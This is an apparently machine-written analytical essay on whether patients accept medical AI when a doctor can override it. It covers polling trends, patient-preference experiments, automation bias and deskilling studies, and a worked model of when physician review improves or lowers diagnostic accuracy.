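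The change in wording doesn't support the idea that comfort rose. Pew's 2026 chart describes a doctor who "used" AI, which sounds milder than the earlier "relied on", so the new wording should, if anything, have made people more comfortable. The gap between men and women also barely changed. In 2022, 54% of men and 66% of women were uncomfortable, according to AI Business' *60% of Americans Don’t Trust AI in Health care*, and in 2026 the figures were 54% and 65%.

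Views on health outcomes also stayed about the same overall, but some groups moved in opposite directions. The share who expected AI to make outcomes worse rose from 29% to 45% among adults under 30, by 11 points among Hispanic adults, and by 12 points among Black adults. The share of people 65 and older who expected better outcomes rose by eight points to 42%.

That last change is the best evidence for Vaidya's claim. Older people see doctors more often, so they probably make up a larger share of patients, as Gallup defined them, than of all adults. Those patients might be growing more favorable toward AI while the country as a whole is not. But expecting AI to help patients in general is different from being comfortable with it in one's own care. Even among people 65 and older, 57% told Pew in 2026 that they would be uncomfortable.

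Ohio State's poll points more clearly to a fall. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) notes that 52% were open to AI in their care in the poll's first survey in 2024, compared with 42% in January 2026. If the 2024 sample was about the same size, the drop is larger than the margin of error on the difference, which would be a little over four points before weighting, or about six with a design effect of 2. Still, the drop rests on two readings from one pollster, and a change in the surrounding questions could account for part of it.

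The share who expected AI to harm the patient-provider relationship fell from 57% to 47%, but the two surveys may not have offered the same choices. In 2026, between 22% and 32% of people were unsure on each of five measures, including this one. Some of the drop may therefore come from people who would once have predicted harm choosing "not sure".

Attitudes to AI outside medicine have worsened. In Pew's June survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI*. Opinion on medical AI has instead held steady, at least on Pew's measures, but that does not mean people have become more comfortable with it.

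Growing use of chatbots also doesn't show that people are comfortable with AI in their medical care. A person can ask a chatbot about a rash and still dislike the thought of their doctor doing so. An Ohio State poll found that openness to AI in medical care had fallen, even though half of the adults surveyed said they had made important health decisions using AI without a professional.

None of these repeated questions mentioned an override, so comfort with AI decisions that a doctor can reverse could have risen undetected. But the preference for a human to make the final decision is not new. A Pew researcher named Tyson, discussing Pew's 2022 survey with the television station KION, said that earlier surveys had found a good amount of support for AI that helps a human make a judgment, and "less so for AI to be the final decision-maker".

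## Whether a doctor's oversight makes patients accept AI

Polls can suggest that people like AI better when a doctor is involved, but can't show that the doctor's involvement is the cause. "Accepting" AI can also mean anything from being comfortable with it to choosing it over a doctor.

### Comfort, trust, consent and choice

Suppose the 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure goes to a clinic where AI sets the dose and her doctor can change it. She would tell a pollster she was comfortable with this arrangement. She doesn't trust the AI, which she expects to make mistakes, but she trusts her doctor to catch them. When she gets the 20-milligram tablets from the pharmacy, she takes them willingly.

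The patient has not given informed consent to the AI's role, because nobody told her that an AI picked this dose. She would have to know about the AI, understand the main risks and alternatives, and agree. She didn't choose the AI over a doctor either, since the clinic offered only one arrangement. The clinic's records would show her following the AI's decisions, even though she believes she is following her doctor's.

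Someone else might choose AI without being comfortable with it. A man who dislikes medical AI may still ask a chatbot about a rash at night because his doctor's office is closed.

Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, asked 1,185 U.S. adults about six medical situations, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator (a simple formula that estimates, say, the chance of a stroke) or a doctor with AI. The odds that people would trust the recommendation rather than distrust it were about 2.3 times as high for a doctor alone as for a doctor with AI, but the odds that they would follow it were nearly the same. When asked which arrangement they preferred, people most often chose the doctor with the calculator.

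So the same people could trust a doctor with AI much less and still be about as likely to do what that doctor recommended. A poll on comfort alone would miss this. (The survey also told participants that AI, unlike a calculator, can't always explain its predictions, which may have lowered trust in it.)

### Why this takes an experiment

Suppose that in one hospital, 70% of patients accept AI in departments where doctors review its decisions, compared with 50% in the other departments. The reviews might explain the difference, or the hospital may have started them in departments where patients already knew their doctors well and might have accepted AI anyway.

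In the questionnaire study *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, the same patients rated their comfort with AI in diagnosis with and without a physician's supervision. Average comfort was 3.90 with supervision and 1.64 without it. Patients who see the two versions side by side can easily tell which one is supposed to be better, so they may exaggerate the difference.

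Splitting the sample at random avoids both problems, because each person reads only one description and the two descriptions differ only in the doctor's oversight. With enough people, the two groups will be alike in age, health and attitudes, so any sizable difference in their answers must come from the descriptions.

Even then, people may assume that AI overseen by a doctor makes fewer mistakes, though the description doesn't say so. If they do, the experiment partly measures their preference for accuracy. Researchers can reduce this problem by also stating the AI's accuracy and varying it separately.

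### Three earlier experiments

The best-known experiments on the subject found that people resist medical AI but that a doctor's involvement can remove the resistance. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), people chose or rated care from a human or an automated provider. They were less likely to use the automated one, and would pay more to switch from AI to a human than from a human to AI. One reason was "uniqueness neglect", the worry that AI will overlook what is particular about a patient.

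The ninth study found no such resistance when AI only supported a human provider's decision. Gallup asked about a different arrangement, in which AI makes the decision and a doctor can override it. The two are easy to confuse, and *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) itself describes the ninth study as one with "human oversight" of the AI's decisions.

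In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) argued that the original data showed a clear preference for AI whenever people knew it outperformed the human. Longoni and colleagues replied in their 2020 article that they had never claimed people always reject AI. In their view, people count automation against a provider, but better accuracy or a lower price can make up for it.

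One of the original studies supports that reply. Participants chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Whether the provider was human or automated mattered most, accuracy mattered almost as much, and price mattered far less. On the study's scale of appeal, an automated provider scored about 30 points lower on average than an otherwise identical human one, but participants varied widely (the standard deviation was 52). If these differences followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have preferred the automated provider at equal accuracy and price.

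Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) got a less encouraging result for oversight in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*. In early 2021 they asked 2,675 U.S. adults to imagine they might have leukemia or sleep apnea. In the scenario, their primary care doctor offered a choice between a human specialist and a clinic where AI did the whole analysis, at the same cost. The specialist was chosen by 52.9% and the AI by 47.1%, after weighting to match the population.

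The researchers randomly added or left out details. Telling people that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by 48%, enough to turn an even split into about 60% for AI. The odds rose by 25% when the doctor said they had been recommending the AI clinic to all their patients. But the doctor's promise to explain the results and incorporate them into their own "ultimate opinion" made no significant difference. If anything, slightly fewer people chose AI, and the estimate is precise enough that a gain of more than one or two percentage points is unlikely.

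The result surprised the researchers, who had expected oversight to help. The study's design may explain it, because the doctor made the same promise about both clinics. A patient who valued the promise would have liked both options better and had no new reason to switch to AI. The result is evidence against the idea that a doctor's judgment is especially reassuring when AI makes the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that patients are indifferent to oversight.

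The most direct challenge came from Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. They showed people identical answers to four medical questions, on subjects such as quitting smoking and acid reflux, and changed only the label. It named the source as a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised and supplemented. (In truth, ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them.)

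In the first study, 1,050 participants rated advice labelled as a doctor's as more reliable and more empathetic than advice with either label that mentioned AI. The effect on reliability was small, just under 0.3 standard deviations. If one person read advice with the doctor's label and another read it with a label that mentioned AI, the first would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if labels had no effect. A second study of 1,230 people in the United Kingdom found the same pattern, and participants were also less willing to follow advice labelled as involving AI.

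In the first study, people rated the AI's advice about the same with or without a doctor's revisions. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 study's finding that resistance disappears when a doctor is involved. The most likely explanation is that in the 2019 study a human made the decision with help from AI, while here AI wrote the advice first and a doctor then corrected it. A label that mentions revisions may also suggest that the AI's answer needed fixing.

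A survey of 524 U.S. adults, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, supports this explanation. Asked which arrangement they trusted most for a complex diagnosis, 62.8% chose a doctor alone, 26.7% chose a doctor who then consults AI for a second opinion, and only 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor checks. Gallup's question is closest to the last of these. The two surveys' results are compatible because a person can be comfortable with an arrangement without trusting it most.

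How firmly a doctor stays in charge may matter too. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when assured that humans would make the decisions. People also don't seem to dislike AI's advice itself. Digital Health Insights reports on an MIT study in which 300 people who didn't know the source rated AI's medical answers as more trustworthy than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong.

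### Oversight compared with accuracy and cost

Newer experiments vary several features at once, so researchers can compare a doctor's involvement with other things patients want. In the largest American one, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to imagine visiting a clinic about a rash. A booth at the clinic photographs the skin, and AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs of visits that differed at random but always cost the same.

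| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
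| AI trained on data representative of the U.S. population | No information on the data | +11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo certification | +11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 points |

People chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41%. The descriptions stated the AI's performance separately, so a belief that AI works better in clinics with a doctor probably explains little of this gap. The gap is good evidence that a clinician's involvement makes people more willing to accept AI, in line with the 2019 studies.

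The 18.4 points are close to the 17 by which Gallup's figure still exceeded Pew's after rough adjustments, but the match may be a coincidence. People in the experiment chose between two visits that both used AI, so they couldn't refuse it altogether. A clinician who is present can also examine the rash and answer questions, so a doctor who can only override the AI would probably add less.

Bracic and colleagues also report only the average effect of each feature, so their results don't show whether people want a clinician just as much when the AI is better than a specialist, which is becoming the more relevant case.

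Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, varied cost as well. They gave 3,030 people in Germany descriptions of hospital AI and asked how much they supported it, on a scale from 1 (fully in favor) to 7 (complete rejection). For diagnosis, support was 0.41 points weaker when AI made decisions independently than when doctors made them with AI's help. Doubling the costs weakened support by 0.47 points, while halving them made almost no difference.

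Accuracy mattered much more than having a doctor decide, which seems a minor concern by comparison. Support was 1.48 points stronger when AI made fewer wrong decisions than doctors, compared with when it made more.

But the experiment counted part of human oversight as "transparency", a feature that combined whether doctors could trace the AI's reasoning with whether anyone monitored the AI. Support was 0.86 points weaker when doctors couldn't trace the reasoning and nobody monitored the AI than when doctors could trace it and someone monitored the AI constantly. If the two effects simply add up, the difference between close oversight and none is about 1.27 points, nearly as large as the effect of accuracy.

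The results for treatment were very similar to those for diagnosis, so it is a little less worrying that Gallup asked about both in one question. In Kühne and colleagues' study, either doctors made the decisions or AI made them independently. No version included the arrangement Gallup described, in which AI decides but a doctor can override it.

In a Danish experiment by Ploug and colleagues, described by Kühne and colleagues, about 1,000 adults chose among hospitals that used AI. They cared most about whether physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, rather than about accuracy. But *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review of choice experiments, found that effectiveness was most often the main influence on people's preferences. It also found that patients and the public put more weight on cost than clinicians did.

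These findings mostly fit the 2019 claim that other considerations can outweigh a human's involvement. They also suggest caution in interpreting the word "override", because patients may want a doctor's oversight mainly because they expect it to prevent mistakes. If they learned that the AI rarely made mistakes, or that doctors seldom caught them, they might value that oversight much less.

### How people rate doctors who use AI

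Patients may be more willing to accept AI when a doctor is involved, but less willing to accept a doctor who uses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed fictional advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 U.S. adults. Some advertisements didn't mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

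Any mention of AI in the advertisement lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 on a five-point scale to 3.32 for administrative AI and about 3.15 for AI in diagnosis or treatment. The effects were fairly small, and an advertisement is an unusual place to learn about a doctor's software. People may wonder, for instance, why a doctor would advertise using AI for paperwork. Even so, the result agrees with the 2024 experiments on advice.

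Trust in a doctor also depends on what the AI does for the doctor. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four eye examinations. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. The difference in willingness to follow the advice was smaller and not statistically significant.

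The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust if the doctor looked at it alongside the images, but not if the doctor assessed the images before seeing it. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor.

People were reassured because the doctor had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, not because the doctor could reject the AI's diagnosis, which was possible in both versions. A clinician who steps in only after AI has decided can't offer that reassurance unless they first review the case without looking at the AI's answer.

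Some studies have found more favorable views of doctors who use AI. Kühne and colleagues describe a British experiment by Nurek and Kostopoulou, in which 730 adults were more satisfied with doctors who used a computer aid. The aid listed possible diagnoses and recommended a test to rule out a serious disease, so patients could see it as an extra precaution. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants were more inclined to return to a medical expert who had automatic AI support than to one working alone, but only after the expert had succeeded. This finding was exploratory, and 10 of the study's 12 comparisons of this kind showed no reliable difference.

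*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, found that most patients in nine studies preferred doctors who use AI to either a doctor or AI alone. In the American survey, however, 62.8% most trusted a doctor alone. Cancer patients may be more open to anything that could catch a tumor, and some of the studies asked about screening, where AI can provide a second check.

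### What people do when no doctor is involved

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining a medical visit. The 2019 studies included some real choices, which also showed reluctance to use AI. The 2024 British experiment also tested behavior by letting participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% saved it when the source was a doctor, 18.5% when it was AI and 23% when a doctor reviewed the AI's answers. Neither AI figure differed significantly from the doctor's, even though participants had rated the AI's advice as less reliable. But saving a link takes only a click and doesn't commit anyone to following the advice.

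The West Health-Gallup report of April 2026 covers people who had already used AI for their health, about a quarter of U.S. adults. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 33% trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither, according to Raynes and Maese. About one in nine said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

Their reasons for using AI help explain this. West Health reports that 71% wanted quick answers, 67% were curious about what AI would say, and 42% wanted help outside normal business hours. None of these reasons requires much trust in AI, since patients can reject its answers themselves and may feel less need for a doctor to do so.

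Of these people, 84% still saw a healthcare provider, and 56% had used AI for research after a visit. But 14% said AI's advice had led them to skip a visit. West Health estimates that this represents roughly 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 66 million people who had ever used AI for health, since 14% of them would be only about nine million.

Whichever number is right, millions of people acted on AI's advice with no clinician who could override it. They didn't necessarily prefer AI to a doctor. Among users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Participants in the American experiments on AI diagnosis were told that every option cost the same, but for many low-income patients the alternative to AI may be no medical advice.

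## Whether doctors can override AI well

Patients who want a doctor to oversee AI probably expect the doctor to catch its mistakes, but a doctor who is allowed to change the AI's decision won't necessarily catch them.

Suppose an AI system doubles the 58-year-old woman's lisinopril to 20 milligrams. Her doctor has to see the new dose before it can hurt her, which depends on how the clinic arranges review. The doctor also needs the relevant facts, such as her kidney results and her fainting two years ago, and the skill to interpret them. Finally, the doctor needs real authority to change the dose. Doctors will override the AI less often if every change requires a written explanation to a manager.

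Doctors also need time. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) spent 519 seconds on the average written case, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 AI decisions would take 144 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks. Most dose changes are simpler than those cases, but a doctor who gives each one 30 seconds can only look for obvious errors.

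A doctor who has all of this can still accept a wrong decision and leave the woman on a dose that makes her faint, or replace a right one and leave her blood pressure too high. The doctor can easily avoid the first mistake by ignoring the AI, or the second by approving everything, but avoiding both requires telling the AI's right decisions from its wrong ones.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. For example, a doctor who has approved 200 sensible doses in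 a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

Doctors sometimes accepted computer errors before modern AI, too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the misreading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. They apparently corrected the computer in the other three quarters, a better record than doctors have had in some experiments with AI.

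*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest of those experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI product suggested a score for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Scored correctly when the suggestion was right | Scored correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
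|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The effect may not be as large in a clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions, and doctors would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

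Having the AI show its reasons, so that doctors can spot bad ones, has not worked very well so far. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from an AI with a built-in bias, and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Adding visual explanations didn't fix this, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of doctors working with AI.

Citations can even make the problem worse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. They also judged whether each source supported the answer.

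In 48 cases, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the right answer. Doctors gave it up in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source backed CORA, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. They didn't reliably notice when a source was about the right disease or drug but didn't prove CORA's answer.

Those numbers are small, and the supportive sources were not randomly assigned, so a doctor already half persuaded by CORA may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result fits other work that Chanda and colleagues cite. In one study, heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced an AI made radiologists defer to it faster, whether it was right or wrong. In another, flawed advice from a language model made doctors less accurate even though they had training in AI.

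Automation bias isn't always this strong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 32 readings, pathologists became less accurate after seeing its output, but only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, or about one for every ten AI mistakes. It probably helped that the pathologists were specialists doing their usual work, with the tissue in front of them.

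A trial with real patients also found less copying than the experiments might suggest. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether a computer could distinguish notes by specialists who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The computer did little better than chance, which is decent evidence that the specialists weren't pasting in the chatbot's assessments. This result doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake, because doctors who barely read the chatbot's output would also have written ordinary notes.

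### Losing the skill to judge

Automation bias concerns doctors who could have spotted an error. Over the years, AI might also make them less able to spot one.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the video. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether routinely using such AI changes how well doctors do without it. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced it. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors.

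Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so it could be anything from slight to very serious. At the central estimate, doctors would miss every adenoma in 60 more patients out of 1,000.

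Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *Fortune*. Doctors who are used to waiting for the AI to put a marker on the screen may search less actively without it. But the study was observational, and the procedures that doctors still did without AI once it was available may have involved different patients. The researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for every other difference.

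Other research suggests that AI may not erode doctors' skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal". AI may teach some doctors what to look for and make others lazy, depending on how they use it, but two studies are too few to settle this.

If the Polish result holds up, patients could still benefit overall while the AI is running, since it may find more extra adenomas than doctors miss through lost skill. But the doctor's power to override the AI would protect patients less, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas without help is also less likely to notice one that the AI failed to mark.

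### Replacing a right answer

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues gave an early sign that doctors can also trust AI too little. The researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either their usual references alone or those references plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% with references alone and 76% with GPT-4 added, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians using references alone.

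The doctors who could use GPT-4 therefore gained very little from a system that was better at the task than they were. Some may have rejected its answers, and others may have asked it only narrow questions and never seen its full diagnosis, so the trial doesn't show how often doctors overrode a correct answer.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer trials have found something similar. *AI Consilium* describes two of them:

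- In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 helped doctors score higher on decisions about patient care. They took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.
- In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues had AI give either the first opinion on a case or the second. Doctors did better both ways than with conventional resources, but again the pair was not clearly better than the AI alone.

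AI helps doctors more reliably than it did in 2024, but they don't reliably improve on its answers. Only their ability to improve on those answers matters for an override, because the patient gets the AI's answer unless the doctor changes it.

The dermatology study allows a direct count of both failures. Accuracy rose from 70.8% when the doctors worked alone to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. But CORA by itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

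| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

Doctors corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases that CORA had got right. In 61 of those 67, they kept their own wrong answer. In the other six, they started with the right answer, saw that CORA agreed, and still changed it to a wrong one.

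In 219 cases, the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. CORA was right in 171 of these (78%), and the doctors' final answers were right in 141 (64%). The doctors told good advice from bad better than chance, but they would have been right more often if they had always sided with CORA.

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of physicians' views on language models, found that much of their skepticism comes from not seeing how the AI gathered its evidence. In high-risk cases, doctors are unlikely to adopt the AI's conclusions without a transparent justification.

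A convincing justification reduces this failure. When CORA was right and the doctor was initially wrong, doctors switched to CORA's answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it and in 34% if they didn't. But sources that looked supportive also made doctors give up right answers when CORA was wrong. Better-looking evidence makes doctors more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong, so it helps only if the evidence is also better when the AI is right.

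### AI that outperforms doctors

The better AI becomes compared with doctors, the more it matters when a doctor wrongly overrides it. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

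*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the hard cases work. The researchers turned 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each consultation starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the AI then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis.

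A separate AI model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file but releases a finding only when someone asks for it. It makes up plausible results for tests that the real patient never had. Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of at least 4 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would be largely the same.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading theory. A fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In the 2025 version, the human doctors had a median of 12 years' experience but worked without references, and they were right in 20% of cases.

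References may explain much of the improvement from 20% to 36%, but a very large gap remained. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) adds that the AI's investigations cost less than the doctors', so the AI did not outperform them by ordering every available test.

General physicians would do better in a clinic than the 36% suggests. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual and confusing, and a real doctor would send many such patients to a specialist. Nobody in the simulation could examine the patient. The AI led by 33 points on the emergency cases, which are a fairer comparison.

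AI has also done better than doctors on the records of real patients, though by a smaller margin. Smithsonian Magazine describes a study that used the health records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel, a Boston hospital. AI reached an exact or very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% for two physicians. The experiment didn't affect the patients' care. Microsoft's researchers plan to test their tool at the same hospital, where it will help sort patients in the emergency waiting room.

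These comparisons tested AI on its own, with no doctor overriding it. They show how often AI is right, which is only one of the three numbers needed to work out whether an override would help.

### When review improves accuracy

Let *a* be the share of cases in which AI is right. Let *r* be the share of the AI's errors that doctors correct, and *f* the share of its right answers that they spoil by replacing them with wrong ones. The accuracy after doctors have reviewed every case is

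final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

The first term is the right answers that survive review, and the second is the wrong answers that doctors fix. Review improves accuracy only if doctors fix more answers than they spoil, so (1 − a)r must be larger than af, or equivalently, f must be below r(1 − a)/a.

MAI-DxO got 83% of hard cases right. The study didn't measure how often doctors would correct its errors or spoil its right answers, so the rates here are illustrative. If doctors corrected 30% of the errors but spoiled 10% of the right answers, accuracy would fall about three points, to 79.8% (0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.30). If they spoiled only 2%, it would rise about three points, to 86.4%. With 30% of errors corrected, review helps only if f, the share of right answers spoiled, is below about 6.1% (0.30 × 0.17 / 0.83).

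With a weaker AI that is right 60% of the time, the same doctors can wrongly override it much more often and still improve the results. If they change 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, the final accuracy is still 66%. Their review helps as long as they change fewer than 20% of its right answers.

The dermatology study measured both rates. The mammogram experiment also gives both, if every miss on a mammogram where the AI's suggestion was right counts as a spoiled answer. The mammogram rows use an AI accuracy of 0.70 because 28 of the last 40 suggestions were right.

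| Case | AI alone (a) | Errors corrected (r) | Right answers spoiled (f) | Limit on f | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.061 | 79.8% |
| Illustration | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.061 | 86.4% |
| Illustration | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 66.0% |
| Illustration | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 70.8% |
| Dermatology questions | 0.875 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.048 | 82.6% |
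| Mammograms, inexperienced | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.085 | 61.7% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.195 | 71.3% |

The dermatologists changed about twice as many of the AI's right answers to wrong ones as they could have while still matching its accuracy. The very experienced radiologists were the only group of real doctors in the table who improved on the AI. They did so by about one point, when 30% of its suggestions were wrong.

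These measured values may not carry over to the arrangement in Gallup's question. In both experiments doctors had to give their own answer, so a doctor who was unsure could keep it. When the AI's decision takes effect by default, an unsure or busy doctor will probably leave it unchanged. That would lower f, perhaps by a lot, but it would also lower r.

Doctors also have to defer a great deal to stay under the limit when AI is much more accurate than they are. Suppose that in 1,000 of the hard cases, AI is right in 830 and doctors working alone would be right in 360. If 51 of those 360 are among the AI's 170 errors, which matches the 30% above, the AI is also right in the other 309. That leaves 521 cases in which the AI is right and doctors working alone would be wrong.

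To do no worse than the AI, the doctors would have to accept its answer in at least 470 (90%) of the 521 cases where it is right and they are wrong, even if they kept their own answer in all 51 cases where they are right and it is wrong. The doctors in the dermatology study accepted the AI's answer 64% of the time when they should have, and kept their own 65% of the time when they should have. At those rates, doctors would get about 677 of the 1,000 cases right, nearly twice as many as they would alone but 153 fewer than the AI.

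The calculation combines two very different studies, so 677 is only a rough estimate. Still, a doctor who defers to the AI nine times in ten will find it hard to stay alert for the tenth case, and hospitals that encourage doctors to question AI more will get more wrong overrides as well as more right ones.

The more accurate the AI is, the fewer of its right answers doctors can change to wrong ones if their overrides are to improve the results. The lung pathology system was right in 97.7% of readings. If pathologists could correct 30% of its errors, they would improve on it only if they spoiled fewer than about seven of every 1,000 right answers.

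Reviewing only a random sample of cases doesn't solve this problem. If doctors review 10% of cases, they correct a tenth as many errors and spoil a tenth as many right answers, so the net benefit or harm is also a tenth as large. Choosing the cases well could change the balance. If the AI can flag the cases in which it is least certain, doctors will review a group in which *a* is lower, where they can make more mistakes of their own before the review does more harm than good.

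*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study of AI that makes suggestions during the consultation, notes that recent trials found larger benefits when doctors had AI training or followed a structured way of working with the AI. So r and f are not fixed traits of doctors, and better training or software might improve both.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

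The formula assumes that every case has one right answer, that this answer depends only on facts the AI has, and that all errors are equally bad. It is therefore not enough to conclude that doctors should stop overriding AI whenever it is more accurate than they are.

Often the doctor knows something that the AI doesn't. If the woman's fainting two years ago never made it into her record, the AI could reason soundly, choose 20 milligrams, and still be wrong for her. The experiments above can't measure the value of this knowledge, because the doctors and the AI worked from the same written questions or images. An override based on a new fact is probably much more likely to be right than one based on a different reading of the same facts. That advantage will shrink somewhat if AI systems get fuller records and ask patients better questions.

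Patients' preferences matter as well. The woman may know that 20 milligrams would protect her heart better but still prefer to stay on 10 and try losing weight first, because she lives alone and fears a fall. A doctor who changes the dose for that reason has done a good job, but a study that compared the dose with a guideline would count the change as a mistake. AI could also ask about preferences, but the patient would still need someone who could act on her answer if the AI didn't.

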